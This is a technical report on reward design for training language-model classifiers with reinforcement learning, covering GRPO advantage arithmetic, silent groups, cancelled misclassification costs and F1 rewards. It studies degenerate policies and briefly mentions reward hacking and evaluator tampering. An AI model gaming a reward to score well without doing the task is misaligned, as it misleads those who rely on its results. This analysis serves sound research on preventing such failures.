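# Reward design and degenerate policies when language models are trained by reinforcement learning to classify

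## Training a language model to classify with rewards

Text classification is the task of giving each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, hateful or harmless, vulnerable code or safe code. To classify a text, a large language model reads it together with an instruction, writes out some reasoning if asked, and ends with a label. Developers have two main ways to improve such a classifier. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes correct outputs and raises the probability that the model produces them. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, gives each answer a single number called the reward, and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a useless classifier can earn a high reward, training may well produce one.

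### One post, from prompt to update

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) describes how Meta trains models to decide whether content breaks a moderation rule. For example, a model might have to decide whether a post offering cheap followers for sale breaks a rule against selling fake engagement. The prompt contains an instruction, the text of the rule, the content under review, and account details such as the bio and follower count. The model works through the rule step by step, then writes a short structured record that ends with its verdict.

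Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for a given input. (Moderators use the same word for their written rules, so calling those documents rules avoids confusion.) The model samples its words at random from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different labels. Each complete output is called a rollout. Suppose an expert has labelled the post a violation, and the training software draws a group of eight rollouts for it, six ending in "violation" and two in "no violation". The simplest reward gives 1 point for a label that matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a second point for output in the required format, which is common practice.

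The software now compares each rollout with a baseline. With the group's mean reward of 0.75 as the baseline, each correct rollout scores 0.25 above it and each wrong one 0.75 below it. This difference is the advantage. The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

advantage × ∇ log π(rollout | prompt),

averaged over the group. The symbol π stands for the policy, and ∇ log π is the change of parameters that makes the rollout more probable. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Most implementations also limit how far one update can shift the probability of an output (clipping), and some add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero because their classifiers did better without it. Then the software samples fresh rollouts for other posts and the loop starts again.

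According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), methods that compare whole rollouts give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. So a sentence of reasoning in a correct rollout becomes more likely even if it had nothing to do with the label.

### Why teams do not simply supply the right answer

SFT on the same post would raise the probability of the target word "violation" directly, without sampling, even if the model had almost never produced it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct label only after the model has sampled one.

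The two methods are more similar than this suggests. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested a procedure that samples several answers per question and fine-tunes the model on only the correct ones, which is in effect SFT on the model's own successes. On three mathematics benchmarks, an improved version of this procedure averaged 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO, the group-based algorithm described below. The improved version learned faster at first, but its outputs also lost variety faster, and GRPO overtook it later in training. The wrong answers therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the model exploring.

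Reinforcement learning is useful for classification because often the labels exist but the reasoning does not. SFT can teach reasoning only if someone writes it, and Zeng and colleagues note that such annotation is costly and uneven in quality. Moderation also has no equivalent of a compiler to check the steps, as Liu and colleagues observe. A reward on the final label avoids both problems, since the model supplies the reasoning itself. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI began training its internal moderation model this way, by rewarding agreement with human experts. Training on labels alone can badly damage a model's writing. In *CLSGen* (2026), Yoon, Zhu and colleagues attached a classification layer to a language model and trained only on the classification objective. After the eleventh pass through the data, the model produced strings of meaningless syllables.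 That set-up is extreme, because the training target contained no text.

Another advantage is that the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. SFT requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas a count of correct labels changes in jumps. The update above uses the reward only as a multiplier, so any program that returns a number can supply it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, gives unit tests, exact-match checks and F1 scores as examples.

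The third argument is that expert labels are scarce, and the evidence for it is more mixed. At Meta, the specialists who write the rules first label a few hundred examples, reviewers then need a couple of months of training, and the trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. In one task, training on 61 examples, chosen because the model's sampled answers to them disagreed, did as well as training on all 677. Their claim of hundredfold efficiency rests on this result. It deserves some caution because the subset counts they give (61 disputed, 566 easy, 76 hard) add up to 703, not 677.

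With plenty of labels, SFT can outperform reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained two Qwen models on four complete public datasets of 1,225 to 16,000 texts, and plain GRPO scored below SFT on every dataset for both models. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, the smaller model reached 82.5% accuracy with GRPO and 91.4% with SFT. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its reasoning model. In vision-language reasoning, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that SFT on 2,000 samples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000, but those 2,000 samples included curated reasoning, which moderation teams usually lack. The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when labels are few and come without written reasoning.

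Many teams use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and then reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after SFT on thousands of examples improved results on all three of their tasks, but the gain shrank as the SFT set grew. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also describes starting with SFT as helpful only under some conditions.

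### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Whichever way a team trains its classifier, it needs a measure of success, and the obvious one misleads when violations are rare. Imagine 1,000 posts of which 50 break the rule. The share of inputs that really are violations, here 5%, is the base rate. A classifier flags 80 posts and gets 40 of those right:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
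| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, (40 + 910) / 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 40 / 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 40 / 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot give a classifier a high F1.

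A classifier that answers "no violation" to every post gets 950 right and 50 wrong, so its accuracy is also 95%. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from the classifier in the table, which catches four violations in five. Its recall and F1 are both zero, so either metric shows the difference.

F1 also has a weakness, because a model that cannot tell the posts apart maximizes it by flagging all of them. It is also harder to use as a reward than accuracy. If each label is rewarded with 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the accuracy. But F1 is computed over a whole set of answers, so a designer who wants to train on it must first decide how much of it to credit to each rollout.

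Some classifiers output a probability instead of a label. The operator then picks the threshold above which a post counts as flagged, and raising it usually increases precision but lowers recall. Adjusting the threshold is only useful if the probabilities are spread out, because if the model outputs 1% or 99% for nearly every post, moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing.

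### Four formulas for the advantage

The reward affects the update through the advantage, and the main algorithms differ in how they compute it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, trains a second model, the value model, to predict the expected reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Kool and colleagues proposed REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models. RLOO has no value model and instead compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others.

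*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a model on school and competition mathematics. GRPO was designed to use less memory and computation than PPO by doing without a value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained and is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. Instead, GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in the original work) and standardizes each output's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

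The table applies each formula to the group of six correct and two wrong rollouts. rᵢ is the reward of one rollout, and the PPO entry assumes the value model predicts 0.70 throughout. The last column follows *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025).

| Algorithm | Advantage | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| PPO | rᵢ − predicted reward | +0.30 | −0.70 | Yes |
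| RLOO | rᵢ − mean of the other rewards | +0.29 | −0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO | (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation | +0.58 | −1.73 | No |
| GRPO without standardization | rᵢ − group mean | +0.25 | −0.75 | Up to a constant factor |

The updates from an unbiased formula, averaged over many samples, point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Clipping can add some bias to any of the four formulas. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that RLOO and GRPO without standardization differ only by the factor G/(G − 1) for a group of G rollouts, which is 8/7 here. This constant factor scales every step equally and doesn't change where training ends up.

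Standardization divides by a standard deviation that varies from group to group, so it gives some inputs more influence than the reward assigned to them. In a two-label task, it can cancel a designer's decision to penalize one kind of error more heavily than the other. Whether this does harm seems to depend on the task. Xiong and colleagues found that standardization made little difference in mathematics training, where GRPO's better performance came mostly from ignoring questions that the model got wrong every time. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast uncertain outcomes and found that standardization made their probabilities extremely overconfident, while removing it was enough to make them well calibrated.

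Verma describes several successors to the original GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and GSPO. Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards long outputs and drops standardization. GSPO corrects for differences between the old and new policy over a whole output rather than token by token.

### Where degenerate policies come from

A degenerate policy is a trained model that scores well while making little use of the information the task requires. The simplest example is a constant policy, such as the classifier above that answers "no violation" to every post. When training produces a policy like this, there are three places to look for what to repair.

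Sometimes a degenerate policy gets the highest possible reward. If the reward counts every violation caught but has no penalty for false alarms, a model can get the maximum by flagging everything. The same problem can occur when a team has no labels and rewards each rollout for agreeing with the majority of its group. A model that gives the same answer to every input gets the maximum reward because its rollouts always agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that, under standard training conditions, GRPO with this reward has one shared answer as a stable end point. Better optimization only makes the model reach the degenerate policy sooner. An accuracy reward is a borderline case. A perfect classifier gets the highest reward, but a model that cannot yet separate rare violations from ordinary posts does best by always answering "no violation".

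In other cases the reward is sound but the algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec rewarded forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states the true probability. PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO without standardization all learned forecasts close to the true frequencies. Standard GRPO, with the same reward and data, pushed forecasts towards 0 or 1. Training with a different algorithm and the same reward can reveal this kind of failure.

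The remaining possibility is that the model gives a correct label with little or no reasoning. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which concerns hateful and propagandistic memes, describes a model that shortened its reasoning or left it empty and still received a high reward. Liu and colleagues saw the same in moderation. They also found that the model's confidence in its label tended to be near 0 or 1, because the reasoning had usually already stated the conclusion. A label-only reward treats empty and good reasoning equally when they lead to the same label, so small pressures elsewhere in training can determine which one the model produces. Empty reasoning may be acceptable to a team that wants only labels, but not if moderators are meant to read the explanations.

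Degenerate policies overlap with reward hacking, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines broadly as exploiting flaws in a reward to raise it without completing the task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) examines tampering, a narrower kind of hacking in which a model corrupts the evaluator. Degenerate policies do not involve tampering. A constant policy, for example, outputs the same label for every input without altering the scoring program.

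Silent groups are a separate problem. If all eight rollouts for a post earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the post contributes no reward-driven update. This happens both when the model always succeeds and when it always fails (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), so a good classifier will produce many silent groups on easy posts. The two problems occur together under a constant policy. Its rollouts all give the same label and so earn the same reward within each group, which makes every group silent, and a reward based only on the label cannot change the policy.

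Loss of output diversity is also easy to mistake for degeneracy. In a small simulation with three equally correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO converged on one of them while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. This is a drawback for questions with many good solutions, but when a post has only one correct label, a classifier should give that label in all eight rollouts. The classifier is degenerate if it also gives that label to every other post.

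## What group-relative advantages do to a two-label task

With two labels and a reward of 1 for the correct one and 0 for the other, every rollout is either right or wrong. GRPO's update for a post then depends heavily on the number of right rollouts in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives this dependence exactly for right-or-wrong rewards, using mathematics problems as its example. It does not discuss class imbalance or misclassification costs, so this report extends its formulas to cover them.

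### Two advantages per group

Suppose k of the G rollouts are right, a share p = k/G. The group's mean reward is p and its standard deviation, σ, is √(p(1 − p)). A right rollout lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it. Dividing both distances by σ gives the advantages:

right rollout: √((1 − p)/p)

wrong rollout: −√(p/(1 − p))

Bay and Yearick also prove that the group's averaged update equals σ times a difference, namely the average of ∇ log π over the right rollouts minus its average over the wrong ones. Without standardization the multiplier is σ² instead. For a group of eight, the numbers are:

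| Right rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier, standardized (σ) | Multiplier, not standardized (σ²) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

When one rollout in a group of eight is right, it gets a large advantage, but because it is the only one, the group as a whole produces a weaker update than an evenly split group. Wrong rollouts in mathematics may give many different answers, but in a two-label task they all give the same label, so the update always includes a push from that label to the right one.

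Standardization gives lopsided groups more weight. With standardization, an evenly split group contributes 1.5 times as much to the update as a group split one to seven; without it, the ratio is 2.3. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting difficulty bias as a limitation of GRPO, but the bias can also help. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable success probability, and trained them with groups of eight. Standard GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99, against 0.88 without standardization. The simulation adjusts each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every post, which causes problems when the classes are imbalanced.

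### Silent groups and constant answers

Now let p be the probability that any one rollout for a post is right, rather than the share in a particular group. All G rollouts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, the chance that all the sampled labels match is under 1% when p is 0.5, about 43% when p is 0.9, and about 92% when p is 0.99. The chance is the same for p and 1 − p, so a model that is confidently wrong about a post gets as few updates from it as one that is confidently right.

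Suppose a model answers "no violation" 99% of the time, whatever the post. It is right 99% of the time on harmless posts and 1% of the time on violating posts. On both kinds of post, about 92% of its groups of eight contain only one label, so every answer gets the same reward and all the advantages are zero. If 50 of 1,000 posts are violations, one pass through the data yields about four groups with nonzero advantages from violating posts and about 73 from harmless posts. Nearly all of those 73 push the model further towards "no violation". If the model reaches 99.9%, more than 99% of groups have zero advantages. A model can get stuck on a wrong constant answer in this way, because it almost never samples the label that would earn a higher reward. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. At 99%, about 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 still have zero advantages.

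A model can enter reinforcement learning already close to this state. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. They calculate that most groups give no learning signal once the success probability falls below 8.3%. More SFT raised the share of single samples that passed the tests before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%, but it lowered the peak chance during GRPO that at least one of ten samples passes from 0.806 to 0.481. Neither a penalty for drifting from the reference model nor label smoothing, which softens the SFT targets, prevented this drop in the most heavily fine-tuned version.

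They attribute this to the extra SFT, which made the rollouts nearly identical and so removed the differences in reward that GRPO needs. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. In one run reported in detail, the success rate of the most heavily fine-tuned version fell from 8.5% to 2.0% between steps 50 and 200, and groups with identical rewards cannot cause a fall by themselves. The ten-sample measure also recovered somewhat afterwards, from 0.176 to 0.331, so the model was not completely stuck. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder, started with success rates of 35% to 41% and did not collapse in this way. Before starting GRPO on a classifier, it therefore helps to sample from the model and count how often it produces the rarer label. Accuracy under greedy decoding cannot show this, because the model always picks the most likely token.

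### How common silent groups are

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a Llama model's recorded success rate over 64 attempts at each. The formula predicts that 44% of the problems would give a silent group when groups have eight samples. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The predicted share falls to 32% at a group size of 16 and 17% at 64. It cannot fall below 11%, the share of problems that the model solved in every attempt or in none.

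In actual training runs with groups of eight, the rates fall on both sides of the 44% predicted for Big-Math. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found silent groups in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps in a GRPO run on the MATH dataset. The rate rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* measures silent groups with the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold such as 0.000001. It reports average rates of 28% to 45% across six Qwen models trained on 500 mathematics problems.

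The same work tested whether the rate predicts final accuracy. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with accuracy about 3 points lower. The rate can therefore serve as an early warning that takes little compute, but the correlation does not establish that silent groups caused the poor results, because model size and problem difficulty also affect accuracy directly.

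Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, with some from programming, and the rates may not carry over to classification. One advantage of two-label tasks is that a model guessing at random is right half the time and so has almost no silent groups. But classifiers often become confident quickly, and then the rate of silent groups alone is ambiguous. A good classifier has mostly all-right groups for violating and harmless posts alike, while a model that always answers "no violation" has all-right groups on harmless posts and all-wrong groups on violations. Logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately for each true label distinguishes the two. The reward curve is not much help either. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of useful advantages among several failures that can look alike on it.

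### Discarding silent groups or repairing them

One common response is dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO. The training software discards silent groups and samples further prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. This requires more rollouts, about 1.8 times as many in an experiment in *Advantage Collapse* and 3.5 times as many in Bay and Yearick's simulation. For the model that answers "no violation" 99% of the time, the software would have to draw about 13 groups for every one it kept. Dynamic sampling also cannot help with a post on which the model never produces the right label. Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to moderation before training started, by selecting posts on which the sampled answers disagreed.

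*Advantage Collapse* proposes a repair that needs no extra rollouts, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When too many groups in a batch have identical rewards, AVSPO adds invented reward values to the calculation of each such group's mean and standard deviation. If all the real rollouts earned 1, the invented values are lower, and every real rollout gets a positive advantage. If all earned 0, the invented values are slightly above 0 (at most 0.1), and every real rollout gets a negative advantage. The invented values have no text, so they affect training only through the advantages of the real rollouts.

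In *Advantage Collapse*, this reduced the rate of silent groups to between 11% and 18%. On one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a 500-problem test set was 65.0% with GRPO, 68.3% with dynamic sampling and 74.1% with AVSPO. Some of the reported gain over GRPO comes from avoiding damage that GRPO did in this set-up. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GRPO left all six models less accurate than before training, and AVSPO did the same to five of them. The largest models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 10 points even with AVSPO.

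A negative advantage on an all-wrong group would be more informative for a two-label classifier than it is in mathematics. With two labels, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely, whereas making one wrong number less likely does not show which number is right. But all-right groups on the majority class would receive a positive advantage at the same time, and with imbalanced classes there are many more of them.

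### Why misclassification costs disappear

Teams rarely consider the two kinds of error equally bad. Suppose a team decides that missing a violation is 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The natural reward is 0 for a correct label, −30 for a missed violation and −1 for a false alarm. Under GRPO, this reward gives exactly the same advantages as a reward of 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one.

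This happens because all the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt. If the post is a violation, every rollout earns either 0 or −30. If it is harmless, every rollout earns either 0 or −1. No group contains both a −30 and a −1, so GRPO never compares them. Subtracting the group mean removes the level of the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. If a fraction p of the rollouts are right and earn H, and the rest earn L, with H greater than L, the standard deviation is (H − L)√(p(1 − p)). Each rollout's distance from the mean also contains the factor H − L, so it cancels.

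If a correct answer earns +5 and a wrong one earns −5, a group of six right rollouts and two wrong ones has a mean reward of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The right rollouts get an advantage of 2.5/4.33, or +0.58, and the wrong ones get −7.5/4.33, or −1.73. Rewards of 1 and 0 gave the same advantages for this group, so the change in reward values cancels out.

This failure is easy to miss because the logged reward still includes the −30 penalties, so the average reward falls when the model misses violations and rises when it catches them. But the size of the penalty does not affect the updates. A team might raise it from 30 to 100, see no change in the model, and conclude that the model cannot learn the rare class.

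### When the size of a penalty still matters

The cancellation is exact only when each group contains two reward levels. A third outcome, such as permission to answer "unsure", breaks it. Suppose a group for a violating post contains four correct labels at +1, two "unsure" answers at 0 and two wrong labels. The table shows the advantages when a wrong label earns −1 and when it earns −30:

| Outcome | Advantage when wrong earns −1 | Advantage when wrong earns −30 |
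|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Unsure | −0.30 | +0.53 |
| Wrong | −1.51 | −1.73 |

Training makes "unsure" less likely with the small penalty, but with the large one it reinforces "unsure" almost as strongly as the correct label. The penalty for missed violations therefore mainly affects how often the model abstains when a post is a violation. Output that the scoring program cannot parse also acts as a third outcome if it has its own reward level.

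Extra reward terms also prevent exact cancellation. If each rollout is also scored on the quality of its explanation, a larger penalty for missed violations makes the label matter more relative to the explanation within violating posts, but it hardly changes the total weight of violating posts against harmless ones. Extra terms can also hide a constant policy. When all eight rollouts give the same wrong label but their explanations earn different scores, the advantages are nonzero and training continues. There is still no rollout with the other label to compare against, so the run may look healthy while only the explanations improve.

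With graded rewards, a wrong rollout can receive a positive advantage if the rest of its group did even worse, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO*. This cannot happen with right-or-wrong rewards, since a wrong rollout is never above the mean. *CoRPO* replaces the group mean with a fixed correctness threshold whenever the mean falls below it, so that rollouts under the threshold never get a positive advantage. In a classifier with an explanation score, a well-written case for the wrong label can gain probability because seven other wrong rollouts were written worse.

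The last exception has little effect in practice. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant does not grow with the rewards. With a constant of 0.0001 and rewards of 0 and 1, it reduces the advantages in the six-to-two group by about 0.02%, so larger rewards could raise them by only about that much. The constant matters only if a team scales its rewards down until their standard deviation is close to it.

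### A model that cannot tell the classes apart

Losing the cost weights does the most harm early in training, or on a task that is too hard for the model. Suppose a model answers "violation" with the same probability q for every post, and let b be the base rate. We write q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the logit, so increasing θ makes "violation" more likely on every post.

For this model, ∇ log π is 1 − q for a rollout that says "violation" and −q for one that says "no violation". The two differ by exactly 1. By Bay and Yearick's identity, a group then raises θ by its σ if the post is a violation and lowers θ by its σ if the post is harmless, before multiplication by the learning rate. Swapping right and wrong does not change σ, so its expected value is the same for both kinds of post. In large groups that value is √(q(1 − q)). Violations make up a share b of the posts and harmless posts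 a share 1 − b, which gives

expected update to θ with standardization = (2b − 1)√(q(1 − q)).

This formula does not include misclassification costs. Whenever violations are the minority, 2b − 1 is negative and the model drifts towards "no violation". Small groups slow the drift but never reverse it.

Without standardization, the costs stay in. Let wP be the cost of a missed violation and wN the cost of a false alarm. Each group's multiplier is now σ² times its cost, and for large groups

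expected update to θ without standardization = q(1 − q)(b × wP − (1 − b) × wN).

For a finite group the right-hand side also has the factor (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for groups of eight. With a base rate of 5% and missed violations weighted 30 to 1, the bracket is 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1, or +0.55. The two formulas push the same model in opposite directions:

| Probability of answering "violation" | Update with standardization | Update without standardization |
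|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | −0.450 | +0.138 |
| 0.10 | −0.270 | +0.050 |
| 0.01 | −0.090 | +0.005 |

The first model ends up answering "no violation" to everything, and the second answers "violation" to everything. At these costs, a model that cannot separate the posts loses an average of 1.5 points per post if it flags nothing (0.05 × 30) and 0.95 if it flags everything. The second model has therefore learned the better constant policy under this reward, while standardization has driven the first to the worse one. Flagging everything is better only when the weighting exceeds 19 to 1, the ratio of harmless to violating posts, so without the 30-to-1 weighting, answering "no violation" to everything would earn the higher reward.

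The same calculation applies to any set of posts that look alike to the model, with b replaced by the share of violations in that set. With standardization, the model learns to flag the set only if more than half of its posts are violations. Without standardization, the cut-off is wN/(wP + wN), or 1/31, about 3%. So if 40% of the posts in a borderline set are violations, the model learns not to flag the set under standard GRPO, although the weights in the reward clearly favour flagging it. Even a fairly good classifier can label obvious cases correctly and still give each borderline set its majority label, whatever weights the team chose.

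A model with a useful clue can avoid labeling every post harmless. Suppose its logit for the violation label is the sum of a part shared by all posts and a weighted feature coded +1 for violations and −1 for harmless posts. If the model starts at even odds and 5% of posts are violations, standardized updates lower the shared part by 0.9 for every 1.0 they add to the feature's weight. The logit therefore rises by 0.1 on violations and falls by 1.9 on harmless posts. The model learns to separate the classes, but at first it learns the harmless posts 19 times as fast. As it becomes confident about harmless posts, more of their groups have identical rewards and produce no update, so violations supply a larger share of the remaining updates. This shift does not happen in an uninformative model, because its groups stop producing updates at the same rate in both classes.

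For that reason, the usual fixes for silent groups do not stop the drift. Dynamic sampling keeps only mixed groups, but if the model is uninformative, violations make up 5% of those groups, just as they do in the full dataset, and the model would reach the constant answer faster. With AVSPO, when 92% of groups of eight are silent, the invented rewards give each rollout an advantage of +0.81 in an all-right group and −0.81 in an all-wrong group. Because there are 19 harmless posts for each violation, the combined updates still favour "no violation".

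### Making the costs count

The simplest correction is to stop dividing by each group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The cost weights then multiply each group's update directly, but lopsided groups get smaller updates, including those in which the model has just begun to find the right label for a rare class. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would also preserve the ratio between the cost weights, because every advantage in the batch has the same divisor.

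A team that wants to keep group standardization can multiply the advantages by a class weight afterwards. The expected update for the uninformative model becomes √(q(1 − q))(b × wP − (1 − b) × wN), where b × wP − (1 − b) × wN is again +0.55 in the example. The factor of 30 has an effect here because it multiplies the standardized advantage, whereas standardization would cancel it if it multiplied the reward. Work on hallucination detection uses this kind of class-aware scaling. Large weights also make the updates larger and noisier because a few violating posts account for much of each batch's update, so the learning rate may need to be lowered.

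Resampling the training data works with either version of the advantage, because it changes b. Showing each violation 19 times as often makes the classes equal in size and removes the average drift of an uninformative model. Showing it 30 times as often raises the share of violations to about 61% and moves the cut-off for look-alike posts to 1/31, the same as with the cost weights. But with only 50 violations, the model sees the same texts repeatedly and may memorize them, even though it samples new rollouts each time. Removing harmless posts avoids the repetition but discards examples of what should not be flagged. Equal shares also do not guarantee a good classifier, because chance can still carry an uninformative model towards one label, where its groups stop providing a training signal.

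Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, tested a related form of weighting on training data that mixed several domains, such as mathematics and film-review sentiment. DISCO (a different method from DisCO) multiplies every reward in a group by a domain weight before subtracting the group mean. Standard GRPO would cancel a weight applied at this point when it divided by the group's standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues say they left out that division to preserve the weights. They weighted domains rather than the labels within a task, but the arithmetic would be the same for class weights, since all rollouts in a group share a true label just as they share a domain.

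DISCO's preferred domain weight is log(1 + 1/s), where s is the domain's share of the training data. This gives a domain with 8.3% of the prompts about three times the weight of one with 75%, whereas weighting by 1/s would give it nine times as much. The logarithmic weight had the best average on all three models used to compare weighting schemes. DISCO had the highest average accuracy on five of six models, each trained on 4,000 examples. The largest gain was on a small Qwen3 model, which averaged 40.9% with DISCO, 36.5% with GRPO and 36.3% with Dr. GRPO. When open-domain questions made up three quarters of the training data, that model's accuracy on film-review sentiment rose from 57.9% with GRPO to 82.6% with DISCO.

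These results support reweighting rare groups less strongly than they first appear to, because DISCO also multiplies rewards by a difficulty weight, roughly 1 divided by the share of correct rollouts in the group. When Zhou and colleagues used only the domain weight, average accuracy changed from 46.2% to 45.9% on one model, from 26.3% to 27.0% on another and by 0.02 points on the third. The domain weights alone therefore made little difference to accuracy, even though the advantage calculation did not cancel them.

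The difficulty weight divides by the share of right rollouts, which changes a group's multiplier from p(1 − p) to 1 − p, so all-right and nearly all-right groups contribute very little. For an uninformative two-label classifier trained with large groups, the expected update to θ becomes b(1 − q) − (1 − b)q = b − q. The model then settles at answering "violation" with probability b, 5% of the time in the example, instead of drifting to never. It still cannot tell the posts apart, but it keeps sampling both labels, so later training can compare them. Small groups lose this effect because a group with no right rollouts contributes nothing to the update, however large its weight. The model stays away from the all-negative answer only if the group size exceeds 1/b, which at a 5% base rate means more than 20 rollouts per post, while DISCO's experiments used between 2 and 16.

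Cost weights and class weights have the same limitation. They multiply the update that a group produces, so even a weight of 30 has no effect when that update is zero. They have to be in place while the model still gives both labels reasonably often. If the model has already settled on one label, a short round of SFT on examples of the other label can restore it, because SFT needs no sampling.

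## F1 and recall rewards that favour labelling everything positive

When violations are rare, a right-or-wrong reward pushes a model that cannot tell posts apart towards always answering "no violation". An F1 reward discourages this, because a classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of zero, but it pushes such a model towards flagging everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by predicting that every example is positive, however rare the positives are.

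### Why flagging everything maximizes F1

In terms of counts, F1 is

2 × true positives / (violations + flagged posts).

Flagging one more post always adds 1 to the denominator. It adds 2 to the numerator if the post is a violation and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of a violation is s, the numerator grows by 2s on average. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions, here 2s, is larger than the fraction itself. In a large set of posts, flagging one more therefore pays if 2s is greater than the current F1, or

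s > F1 / 2.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.62 therefore maximizes F1 by flagging every post with at least a 31% chance of being a violation. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 50%.

A classifier with no information gives every post the same probability of being positive, the base rate b. If it flags c of n posts, its expected F1 is 2cb / (bn + c). This increases with c, so the classifier scores highest by flagging every post, which gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b).

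| Base rate | Flag everything | Flag at random, half the posts | Flag at random, at the base rate | Flag nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 |

At a base rate of 0.9, a program that prints "violation" every time gets an F1 of 0.95, which would impress most readers of a results table. The score also depends on which class the team calls positive. If harmless posts were the positives, the base rate would be 0.1, and the best constant answer, "harmless", would get an F1 of only 0.18.

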